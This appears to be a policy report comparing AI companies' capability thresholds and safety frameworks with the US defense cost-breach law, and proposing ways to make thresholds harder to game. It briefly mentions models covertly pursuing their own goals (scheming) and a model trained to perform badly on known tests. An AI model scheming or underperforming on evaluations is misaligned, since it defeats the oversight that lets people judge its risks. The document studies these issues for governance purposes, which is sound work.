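New York is still building the capacity to enforce its law. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would go beyond making companies follow their own plans. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

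The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the Code define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the American states. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

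OpenAI used this freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet the California and EU rules. It describes its tiers for cyberattacks as "measurable thresholds" but defines them in words. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, has to decide what counts as meaningful.

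The framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU's Code. This risk resembles persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI has not set tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory.

OpenAI also commits to reviewing this framework at least once a year. It will present material changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with reasons within 30 days. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. The framework makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

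Anthropic and OpenAI both keep these legal documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and addresses SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The separation lets a company promise more than the law requires, but regulators may be unable to enforce those extra promises. A company that weakened only its voluntary policy might not have to justify the change to a regulator.

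### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers need a simple way to decide which AI models to regulate, and they have mostly used the amount of computation used in training. California and New York set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

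The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Both states also have a revenue test. A developer must publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates makes it harder to avoid the rule by moving a model into a small subsidiary. But a well-funded new company could train a powerful model before it had much revenue, and would face only the lighter duties.

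Computation is easier to count than capability, but it becomes a worse measure of capability as methods improve. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the computation developers used for training grew by a factor of 4.2 each year between 2018 and 2024. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after initial training a factor of 3, though the last figure was informal. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year, but a count of training operations captures only the factor of 4.2.

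The other two factors multiply to 8.4. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.2 × 10²⁵ one year later, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ two years later. The one-year model would fall below the state limits and the two-year model would fall below the EU's as well, though all three would be equally capable.

A developer could also deliberately stay below a computation limit, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting training into stages. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no computation limit and covers small models derived from larger ones if their abilities rise unexpectedly.

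No public evidence establishes that a developer has deliberately kept a model below one of these limits. Carril could detect avoidance in federal purchasing because the government records the value of every contract. Leading AI companies often don't disclose how much computation they use, so a researcher can't easily check whether models cluster just below 10²⁶. Even if they did, the reason might be that smaller models are cheaper to run.

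The largest companies have little to gain from staying below the limit, because once a developer has trained one model above it, the developer must publish and follow a framework whatever the size of its next model. A company about to train its first model above the limit has more reason to stay below it.

### The case for and against exits

The main argument for exits is that a company that pauses alone may leave the world no safer, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause commitment. If a careful company withdraws a model because its safeguards fall slightly short, and its customers switch to a competitor's equally capable model with almost no safeguards, dangerous users still have the same capabilities. An exit also lets a company proceed when the threshold itself was set wrong, much as certification lets the Pentagon keep a weapon it still needs after a cost breach.

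Marginal-risk arguments can mislead when several companies make them at once. Suppose two companies each release a model with weak safeguards, and either model alone would create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If an attacker needs only one of them, the risk with both available is still about 1%. Withdrawing either model would change almost nothing, so each company can truthfully report that it adds very little risk. Yet the companies are jointly responsible for the full 1%, which would disappear if both withdrew their models.

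The calculation is sound if a company can't influence its competitor, but much less convincing if the competitor is making the same calculation and might respond to a pause, an agreement or a law. Anthropic's first policy avoided the problem by not counting other companies' models.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer helps only if that developer has reasonable safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with one company at 20 and the rest at 80, and every company adopted OpenAI's clause, those at 80 could in principle drop to 21 and still keep that part of their promise. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a company that applies it alone faces the same problem as in the two-company example.

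Competition is a reason to allow some exceptions, but a weaker reason to let the company that benefits decide when they apply. That company has incomplete information about its competitors' safeguards and a financial interest in finding them inadequate. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

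## How far does the defense record apply to AI companies?

The defense record is useful for identifying the ways people get around a threshold, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often AI companies will do so. Most differences between the two settings make gaming more tempting or harder to detect in AI. The main exception is that a company that can rewrite its own threshold has less need to distort an estimate.

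No published study appears to apply the Nunn-McCurdy record to AI safety policies, so no specialist in either field has tested the comparison made here. The closest work concerns other rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes an article on "governance misspecification", which occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that stops working because of careless drafting or new technology. The article uses historical case studies and discusses computing limits for AI.

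Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators often limit the estimated probability of harm. They expect that setting such a limit in advance would make it harder for an AI company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but would also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In defense programs, officials weakened even the constraint of a limit set in advance, because they could replace the baseline after costs had grown.

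### The measure and the reference point

A weapon's unit cost is a forecast for years, but auditors can eventually compare the estimate with what the government paid. Gansler and colleagues note, however, that regular reports to Congress stop once a program has received 90% of its units or spent 90% of its planned budget. The reports therefore don't cover spending while the weapon is in service, which is usually the most expensive part of its life.

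Bills eventually show what a defense program cost, but there may never be a comparable record of how dangerous an AI model is. If nobody attempts an attack with the model, its real ability to help an attacker stays unknown. If somebody does, investigators may be unable to tell how much the model contributed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of military AI, draws a similar contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, whose power can be demonstrated physically. It calls general benchmarks a "weak substitute" for evaluating what AI systems do in use.

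Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert companies' worded thresholds into amounts of expected harm. For each kind of attack, their formula is:

Expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. For cyberattacks, they assumed worldwide losses of about $500 billion a year without AI, based on an estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

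The uncertainties in the three factors multiply. If an analyst could defend doubling or halving each factor, the highest defensible answer would be 64 times the lowest. Few defense program offices could defend unit-cost estimates that far apart. Because measurement is difficult, estimates are easier to game in AI, and anyone who suspects gaming is less likely to be able to prove it later.

AI companies sometimes have a commercial reason not to understate what their models can do. They want customers and investors to believe the models are capable, and the coding skill they advertise overlaps with the skills needed for cyberattacks and AI research. They gain nothing from advertising help with biological weapons, so understatement is probably a greater risk in that area.

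Baseline resets have a less exact counterpart in AI. Cost growth is measured from a baseline, so replacing the baseline erases past growth. Most capability thresholds describe a level of ability, and when a company rewrites one, readers can compare the old and new text. A concealed reset is therefore less likely than it was at the Pentagon before 2006, when Congress often learned of new baselines months later.

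Restoring an old reference point is harder in AI, though. GAO could calculate cost growth from an original baseline with simple arithmetic. To apply an old capability definition to a new model, someone has to run tests and decide again what the words meant. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. A company can therefore disclose every revision and still leave outsiders unsure whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross.

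### Who sets the trigger level and controls the exit

AI companies can usually amend their own thresholds, whereas Pentagon officials could not amend the ones that applied to them. Companies are therefore probably less likely than those officials to game a threshold covertly and more likely to rewrite it openly. A company can also comply fully with its policy while the policy constrains it less and less.

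Self-written thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's high threshold for cyberattacks without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. The Army and the Navy, by contrast, must use the same percentages for a critical breach.

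Government-written thresholds would not remove the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal framework for relying on measurements that don't yet exist. Under the framework, CAISI, the government's AI standards center, would develop those measurements with the companies it would be measuring. The Pentagon has a similar weakness, because program offices supply their own cost estimates. Fixing a threshold in law would make it harder to rewrite, but would also increase the pressure on whoever produces the measurement.

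The decision to continue after crossing a threshold is also more open to self-interest in AI. A Secretary of Defense who certifies a program is senior to its managers and has to take money from other programs to pay for the overrun. An AI company's chief executive decides whether to proceed with a product that the company's income depends on. Secretaries nearly always let programs continue, so even an official with some distance from a project may not judge it strictly.

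### The consequence when a rival is waiting

Weapon programs compete hardest for funding before they start. Once under way, they seldom lose their work to a competitor because of a delay. An AI company that pauses, however, can lose customers, staff and investment to rivals within months. Crossing a threshold can therefore harm an AI company more than a breach harms a program office, which makes gaming more likely.

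Competition also affects how companies write their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement in its framework that its measures will work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". They warn that if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, the others will face pressure to match it. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in marginal-risk arguments, since each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

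The pressure to game a threshold depends on what a company must do when a model crosses it, so the pressure probably eased at Anthropic once it dropped its commitment to pause. Competitors may also provide some check, since each has an interest in testing the others' released models and publicizing their weaknesses.

### Speed and the number of cases

Weapon programs that entered development between fiscal 1970 and 1997 lasted an average of about 13 to 15 years, according to McNicol, while AI companies often replace their models within months. When costs grow slowly, a program manager has time to see a breach coming and seek a new baseline or a smaller order. A model's abilities may jump past a threshold between tests, which leaves the company less time to prepare a way around it. The model's successor will also need testing soon, so a company that understated the first model's abilities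 would have to understate the next one's to keep up the practice.

AI models are developed faster than weapons, which makes long concealment less likely but makes briefly understating an estimate more rewarding, because a company may need to avoid a finding for only a few months. By the time outside reviewers dispute the estimate, the company may have released the model and started work on the next one. Delay weakens oversight even at the Pentagon's slower pace. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts complain Congress has little opportunity to act by the time it hears of a breach.

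The small number of AI companies makes any pattern hard to establish. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish safety policies and twelve had done so, according to METR. Even with decades of defense data, researchers have disagreed about the effect of a single reform. McNicol recounts that a 1979 study credited David Packard's 1969 changes with reducing cost growth, while a study the next year reached the opposite conclusion. Two studies in the early 1990s also disagreed. With few cases to compare, a company can plausibly explain each doubtful decision as an isolated one. This weakens one deterrent to gaming, though it doesn't itself cause gaming.

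### Three claims about thresholds

The claim that thresholds cause gaming requires evidence that people behave differently because a threshold exists. The best evidence is Carril's study of federal purchasing, in which contracts clustered below the old limit and then below the new one when the limit moved. For major weapons, the direct evidence is one manager's reported explanation for cutting a helicopter order. The 2006 amendment revealed cost growth that baseline resets had hidden, but agencies also reset baselines for computing projects that the Nunn-McCurdy Act did not cover, so its thresholds may not have caused the resets. In AI, Karnofsky's account is evidence of pressure on staff, and the timing of policy revisions is suggestive, but neither proves that anyone distorted a result.

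Researchers also lack a good comparison group without thresholds. Smirnoff and Hicks (2008), in *The impact of economic factors and acquisition reforms*, compared cost overruns across the military services from 1979 to 2002. Their data covered only about three years before the Act, and all the services came under it at once. Other changes in the early 1980s, such as the defense buildup, could therefore look like effects of the law. Smaller programs outside the law might serve as a comparison, but they don't file the same cost reports. Three of the twelve AI companies with published policies had no capability thresholds in December 2025, but they differ from the other nine in products and resources, so a simple comparison would reveal little.

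A threshold can prompt real improvement as well as evasion. Gansler and colleagues cite the Virginia-class submarine as a program that cut costs substantially after high cost growth. A count of breaches can't show whether programs avoided one by improving or by gaming the measure.

The defense record gives stronger support to the claim that thresholds expose misjudgment that would exist anyway. Cost estimates were too low long before 1982, and studies found no clear change when the Act began. This doesn't rule out gaming, because optimism can cause an overrun and the threshold can then create a reason to hide it. There is no similar record for AI from before 2023, when companies began publishing these policies. But Anthropic found that some of its definitions were vague when it tried to apply them, which fits the claim.

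Counting only some cases can distort evidence of misjudgment. Gansler and colleagues report RAND's finding that development costs for completed 1990s programs had grown about 20% after five years. Including unfinished programs raised the figure to 50%, because troubled programs take longer to finish. A similar bias could affect AI, since the public learns little about models that companies never release. Much of the evidence about revisions and testing errors also comes from Anthropic, which discloses more than most companies, so a more secretive company could look more reliable than it is.

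The claim that people game numerical thresholds more than worded ones has the least support. Gaming is easier to detect when the threshold is numerical, which biases any comparison. Suppose people game 20 of 100 numerical thresholds and 30 of 100 worded ones. If auditors detect 80% of the numerical cases but only 20% of the worded ones, they will find 16 numerical cases and 6 worded ones. Numerical thresholds will appear to be the greater problem, even though people gamed the worded ones more often.

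The Nunn-McCurdy Act contains both numerical and worded tests. Its numerical trigger produced dozens of critical breaches, but the Pentagon rarely found that a program failed the conditions for certification, which are mostly stated in words. This suggests that worded tests can be at least as easy to pass as numerical ones. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the two tests serve different purposes and the Pentagon may have had good reasons to keep most of the programs. AI companies have changed both numerical and worded thresholds, and there are too few cases to tell which kind they game more.

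### Whether revision is simply learning

Defenders of the companies can argue that a young field must revise its rules, and that freezing the first ones would be worse. OpenAI wrote its original framework when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Pistillo observes that by early 2025 OpenAI's newer models had raised concerns about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and the framework did not cover that risk. A frozen rule could therefore have been too lenient as well as too strict. Pistillo criticizes the companies for lacking a clear procedure for regular updates, which is nearly the opposite of saying they revise too much.

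The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators rely on. US aviation rules can limit catastrophic failure conditions to one in a billion per flight-hour, and AI companies cannot approach that precision. The Forum, an industry body, also says it is still an open question how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold.

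This is a good reason not to treat the number of revisions as a measure of gaming. Congress has also amended the Nunn-McCurdy Act repeatedly, sometimes to close gaps that became clear only in practice. But learning is a weaker explanation for changes that consistently spare a company a burden it is about to face. The Forum itself argues for setting thresholds in advance because safety decisions may otherwise become "more ad hoc". A company loses much of that benefit if it settles a threshold's definition only after seeing the model's results.

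The defense record also gives reason to doubt that experience alone will solve the problem. Cost estimators had decades of data, yet first estimates stayed too low on average because programs still had to compete for money and low estimates helped them get it.

### Whether the defense record is too optimistic

The opposite objection is that AI companies will behave worse than the Pentagon did. Defense officials worked under percentages set by Congress and kept records that GAO could audit, yet Congress took more than two decades to start measuring cost growth from the original baseline. Most AI companies write their own thresholds, and they often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. If gaming persisted under the defense rules, it should be at least as easy under the rules AI companies set for themselves.

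This objection is a good reason to think that a self-written threshold may not constrain a company much, but a weaker reason to expect that staff will often distort results in secret. A company that can amend its policy, or proceed after publishing a risk report, has less reason to risk hiding a finding. Companies that volunteered for thresholds may also care more about safety than those that did not, although publicity and the prospect of regulation could have motivated them too.

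The defense record may apply more closely to AI companies as laws become stricter. California can already penalize a large developer for ignoring its own framework. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo annual independent audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. If lawmakers eventually set the thresholds themselves, companies will be unable to rewrite them and will have more reason to look for convenient tests and assumptions, much as Pentagon officials adjusted baselines and order sizes because they could not change the percentages.

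## Which design changes would make capability thresholds harder to game?

The most useful changes would stop a company from measuring its own models and granting its own exceptions. They are the hardest to arrange, because few suitable evaluators exist. Companies could make easier changes in their next policy updates, such as reporting each model against old thresholds as well as new ones. No single change is enough, because blocking one way around a threshold gives companies more reason to use the others.

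### Keep the original threshold on record

A company that rewrites a threshold could keep the original wording beside the new one and report every model against both, so that readers see what the revision changed in practice. The defense record supports this remedy more clearly than any other, because the 2006 amendment revealed at least eleven hidden breaches within months. But an AI policy should not copy two exceptions in the law. Congress exempted the programs with the largest overruns, and it still lets officials replace an original baseline after a critical breach.

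Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old version to a public archive, with the date it was set and the original deadline. For thresholds, it would also have to apply the old wording to each new model.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows what readers would learn if a company had to report against both the old and new versions of a threshold. In April 2026 the threshold still covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that this wording, taken literally, described Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anthropic added that the literal reading did not match the dangers the policy was about, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It changed the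 wording the next month. That may well have been the right call, but if Anthropic had to report against both versions, it would have to keep explaining why the old wording no longer mattered.

Other companies have revised their thresholds with less explanation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind once described its AI research threshold as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which removed both the number and the reference period. They write that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy or weakened it.

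Reporting against two thresholds takes more work, and an old test is no longer worth running once every model gets nearly full marks. A company could exploit this by retiring an inconvenient test early, so the policy should allow retirement only after a model has crossed the test's threshold, and should count all stronger models as having crossed it too. The company could also interpret its old wording in its own favor, so an outside evaluator would have to decide what the wording meant.

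### Slow down changes that loosen a threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A stricter rule would let the company tighten the policy at once, but any change that loosened it would need an outside body's approval and a 90-day delay. The company would have to use the old wording to judge any model it had already tested.

A 90-day delay before threshold changes take effect would have mattered in July 2026, when Anthropic added a condition to its AI research threshold a week before the cutoff date for its next Risk Report. The new wording would have applied from October 6, so Anthropic would have had to assess its July models under the April version, and some of them may have crossed that threshold.

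In 2007 the Pentagon tried a different rule, which barred officials from revising a baseline to avoid a breach. Unlike a fixed delay, which works whatever the motive, that rule can be enforced only if someone knows why an official wants the revision.

The drawback is that a company has to keep a mistaken rule for three months, which is a long time when models change so quickly. It could use a temporary waiver until then. A company might also call a loosening a clarification, so the outside body should decide which changes count as loosening. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this at Anthropic. It already has to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but the Board only has to consult it on changes to the policy.

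### Fix the test before anyone sees the score

Staff can move a score by choosing the tasks, the prompts or the number of attempts. To prevent this, a company could give an outside party a written test plan before testing starts. The plan would list the tasks, the number of runs, the tools and computing budget for each run, and the faults that would justify discarding a run. The plan would also stop the selective reruns in the earlier sampling example.

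An outsider has to review the plan as well as receive it. The Pentagon wrote its own policy on which cost increases to leave out, and eight programs avoided reporting a breach as a result.

The computing budget can matter as much as the number of runs. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A model that fails every run at one budget might succeed at a larger one, so the plan should base the budget on what a serious attacker could afford.

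A company could commit in advance to a minimum set of tests and a minimum effort on each. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance partly because a fixed list can miss new dangers. That is a good objection to a complete list, but a minimum would still let the company add tests and better techniques. It could use the added results to raise its estimate of the model's ability, but not to lower it.

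A company could still choose a very hard test at the outset, or train its model to do badly on a test it knows. Evaluators can reduce the second problem by keeping some tasks secret, but then the public can't check whether those tasks were any good.

### Have someone else measure

Independent cost estimates improved on the services' own figures, but the Pentagon seldom adopted them in full when they were higher. An AI policy should therefore say what happens when two estimates disagree. The simplest rule is to use the higher estimate of a model's ability unless the company publishes a waiver. Because some evaluators will overestimate, the company will sometimes add safeguards it didn't need under this rule.

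Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail what such evaluators would need in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including models in internal use, and to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. Auditors would have access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of governance and computing use, and staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

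Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules that mostly concern money and careers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Audit findings would lapse when their key assumptions no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model.

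Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. They recommend Level 1, which they equate with current best practice, for frontier developers in general, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider Levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. An audit in the next few years could therefore catch careless testing and some dishonesty, but it would not reliably catch a determined effort to deceive.

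There are few suitable auditors. METR and a few other organizations can assess dangerous capabilities, but there is no accredited profession. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 policy that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing Risk Reports. The company also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not whether its conclusions about risk are right. A paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes an accreditation program and a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, and might benefit from more auditing, but their account of the shortage matches Anthropic's.

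GovAI points out that companies could help end the shortage of reviewers by committing to work with them, which would show demand. A reviewer that depends on a few companies for work and access may still hesitate to criticize them. Anthropic excludes only reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on companies like itself, so a reviewer could still depend on them heavily.

### Act early, and when in doubt

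An early-warning level gives a company time to prepare before a model reaches the real threshold. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's warning level for cyberattacks in 2025, the company said it had sped up its work on safeguards and that a revision in the next few months might reach the threshold itself. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcome the disclosure but call it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was and whether the model had crossed it. They recommend building margins of safety into thresholds and involving people outside the industry in setting them.

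The Pentagon's 10% and 15% levels worked as early warnings, but they also gave program managers time to seek a new baseline. After an early warning, an AI company should therefore freeze the threshold and the test plan until the next result is in.

A margin covers errors in measurement, but the policy also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. If the threshold were a 30% success rate, both intervals would include it. Neither result would then require the company to act under a policy that demands proof that a model is above the threshold, but both would under a policy that requires action unless the evidence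 rules that out.

Putting the burden of proof on the company also removes the incentive for vague or weak testing, because a test with few runs can't show that a model is below the threshold. The Nunn-McCurdy Act has a similar provision, which requires a manager to report immediately on reasonable cause to suspect a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI both put the burden on themselves when they adopted biological safeguards in 2025, but Anthropic did not do so when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Zinner, it wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If safeguards applied unless the company could rule out a crossing, that doubt would probably have been enough to require them.

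The drawback is false alarms, which become more common as models become too capable for the available tests. If the safeguards are very expensive, staff will also feel more pressure to sound certain, so this remedy works only if the company can bear the consequences.

### Choose consequences the company would carry out

A critical breach is presumed to lead to termination, but the Pentagon nearly always avoids it. A milder consequence, the loss of milestone approval, has had more effect. The Sentinel missile program lost that approval in July 2024 and still lacked it in early December 2026, by which time the Air Force had redesigned much of the project. Anthropic's implied promise to pause was as drastic as termination, and the company withdrew it in February 2026.

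A policy could instead have several steps. A company might first limit a model's dangerous abilities to vetted customers, then restrict its use by staff, then hold back stronger models until outside testers have failed to get around the safeguards. OpenAI took a step of this kind in April 2026, when it rated GPT-5.5 as past its high threshold for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started an access program for trusted users.

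Smaller steps, such as restricting access to a model, may not reduce harm enough. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, for the most capable models, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. The estimate depends heavily on their own assumptions, but it shows how strict vetting might have to be. A company could game this step by approving almost everyone who applies, so auditors would need to test the vetting, for example by submitting false applications and counting how many are approved.

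A set of graduated responses that doesn't end in a pause also gives up the strongest response to the worst dangers. A company could keep the pause for clear and extreme cases, but it might later withdraw that promise too.

### Let exceptions expire

A certification from the Secretary of Defense identifies who is responsible, but it has no end date. Secretaries have signed nearly every one, so a signature alone is evidently a weak deterrent. If a waiver of AI safeguards has an expiry date, the safeguards return on that date unless the company successfully makes its case again.

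A waiver in an AI policy should state the model's score, the threshold, the reason for proceeding, the substitute precautions and the end date. The chief executive and someone from an outside oversight body should sign it, and the company should publish it before it takes effect. Many policies don't make clear who would be responsible. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies a score of zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. OpenAI did better on oversight, because a committee of its board can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them.

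Attackers may learn from a published waiver that a safeguard is missing, so the company might have to withhold some details. The company could also game an expiry date by repeatedly renewing the waiver. A limit of one renewal would prevent that unless the company amended the policy. The 90-day delay would then apply.

### Reporting without automatic consequences

Anthropic's current policy takes nearly the opposite approach. The company publishes its assessment of the risks every three to six months, and its leaders decide case by case what to do. The main advantage, which Karnofsky points out, is that staff can report a dangerous ability more honestly when the report doesn't threaten to stop the company's work. The assessments also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. GovAI says no other frontier company reports on such models in a structured way. Anthropic has also promised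 to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

In exchange, the public can no longer be sure that a finding will lead to anything. The Nunn-McCurdy Act treats significant breaches this way, and the evidence that its reports reduced costs is weak. GovAI is also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI suggests modest commitments that wouldn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or Board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

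Separating reports from consequences makes sense while companies measure their own models, because harsh consequences would distort the measurements. The case for separating them is weaker if an independent evaluator measures the models. Evaluators don't lose sales when a model crosses a threshold, so the consequences can be firmer without giving evaluators much reason to bias the result.

### Thresholds stated as levels of risk

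A company could instead set a limit on the harm it is willing to risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, capping the increase in the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage. Staff would then trace the ways a model could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold at the point where a model would be capable enough to exceed the limit.

Suppose a company accepts at most one extra successful attack per century, or 0.01 a year. If attackers make ten attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, the model can add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance, because 10 × 0.1% = 0.01. The capability threshold is then a doubling of attackers' success rate, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

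This approach gives a reason for where the threshold is set, and a company that wants to move it has to say which assumption has changed. It also allows comparison between dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the company can easily adjust the assumptions in its own favor. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, and if the company assumes five a year instead of ten, the threshold would allow the model to triple the success rate to 0.3%.

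Companies could also game a threshold by splitting one danger into several categories. If an AI company split a danger into six categories and gave each the original limit, it would allow itself six times as much total risk. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the total.

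Koessler and colleagues suggest making low estimates harder to arrange by asking different experts about each stage of an attack. An expert who sees only one stage has less opportunity to steer the overall estimate. But the stages are related. Anterola and colleagues note that a team skilled enough to modify a pathogen is also more likely to succeed at turning it into a weapon, so each expert must assume that the attackers have completed the earlier stages.

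Society would also have to agree on a risk limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found that acceptable annual probabilities ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. For now, they recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. That seems right because, although capability tests are hard to interpret, other people can try to reproduce their results.

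### Thresholds shared across companies

Anterola and colleagues propose that all frontier companies share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. Their example is the two models tested on the simulated network attack in April 2026. OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy required nothing because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Under the shared threshold, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

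The lowest level in the proposal applies when a model's rate of completing the attack is distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval used to judge this is meant to keep one noisy run from deciding the outcome, but a single success in any number of runs puts the bottom of the interval above zero. That is reasonable for a dangerous ability, since one success proves that the model can do it. The larger problem is that a model with the ability can fail every run by chance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of ten runs about 60% of the time, but all of fifty runs only about 8% of the time. A shared threshold therefore needs a shared and fairly large number of runs.

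A shared minimum standard would reduce the pressure to match the weakest competitor, but it would also give every company the same test to train for and the same blind spots. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number. They describe their cyberattack threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because California can penalize a company for breaking its own policy but not for missing a shared standard. US defense cost-breach law applied the same percentages to every military service, but officials could still reset baselines and choose favorable assumptions.

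### A threshold written out in full

The threshold below is for a hypothetical company, and its figures are illustrative. It uses a simulated network attack like the one Anterola and colleagues discuss.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can take over a medium-sized company's network without human help. |
| Proxy test | An outside evaluator runs the simulated attack 50 times, ten times on each of five secret networks. The score is the share of runs in which the model completes the whole attack. |
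| Elicitation | The evaluator uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the best available tools and 100 million tokens per run. It discards a run only for a fault on a list fixed in advance. |
| Original level | 20%, set in January 2027. It stays on record permanently. |
| Current level | 30%, in force since January 2028, after outside approval and a 90-day delay. |
| Margin | A model is below a level only if a model exactly at that level would score so low less than 5% of the time. It may complete at most 5 attacks to clear the original level and 9 to clear the current one. |
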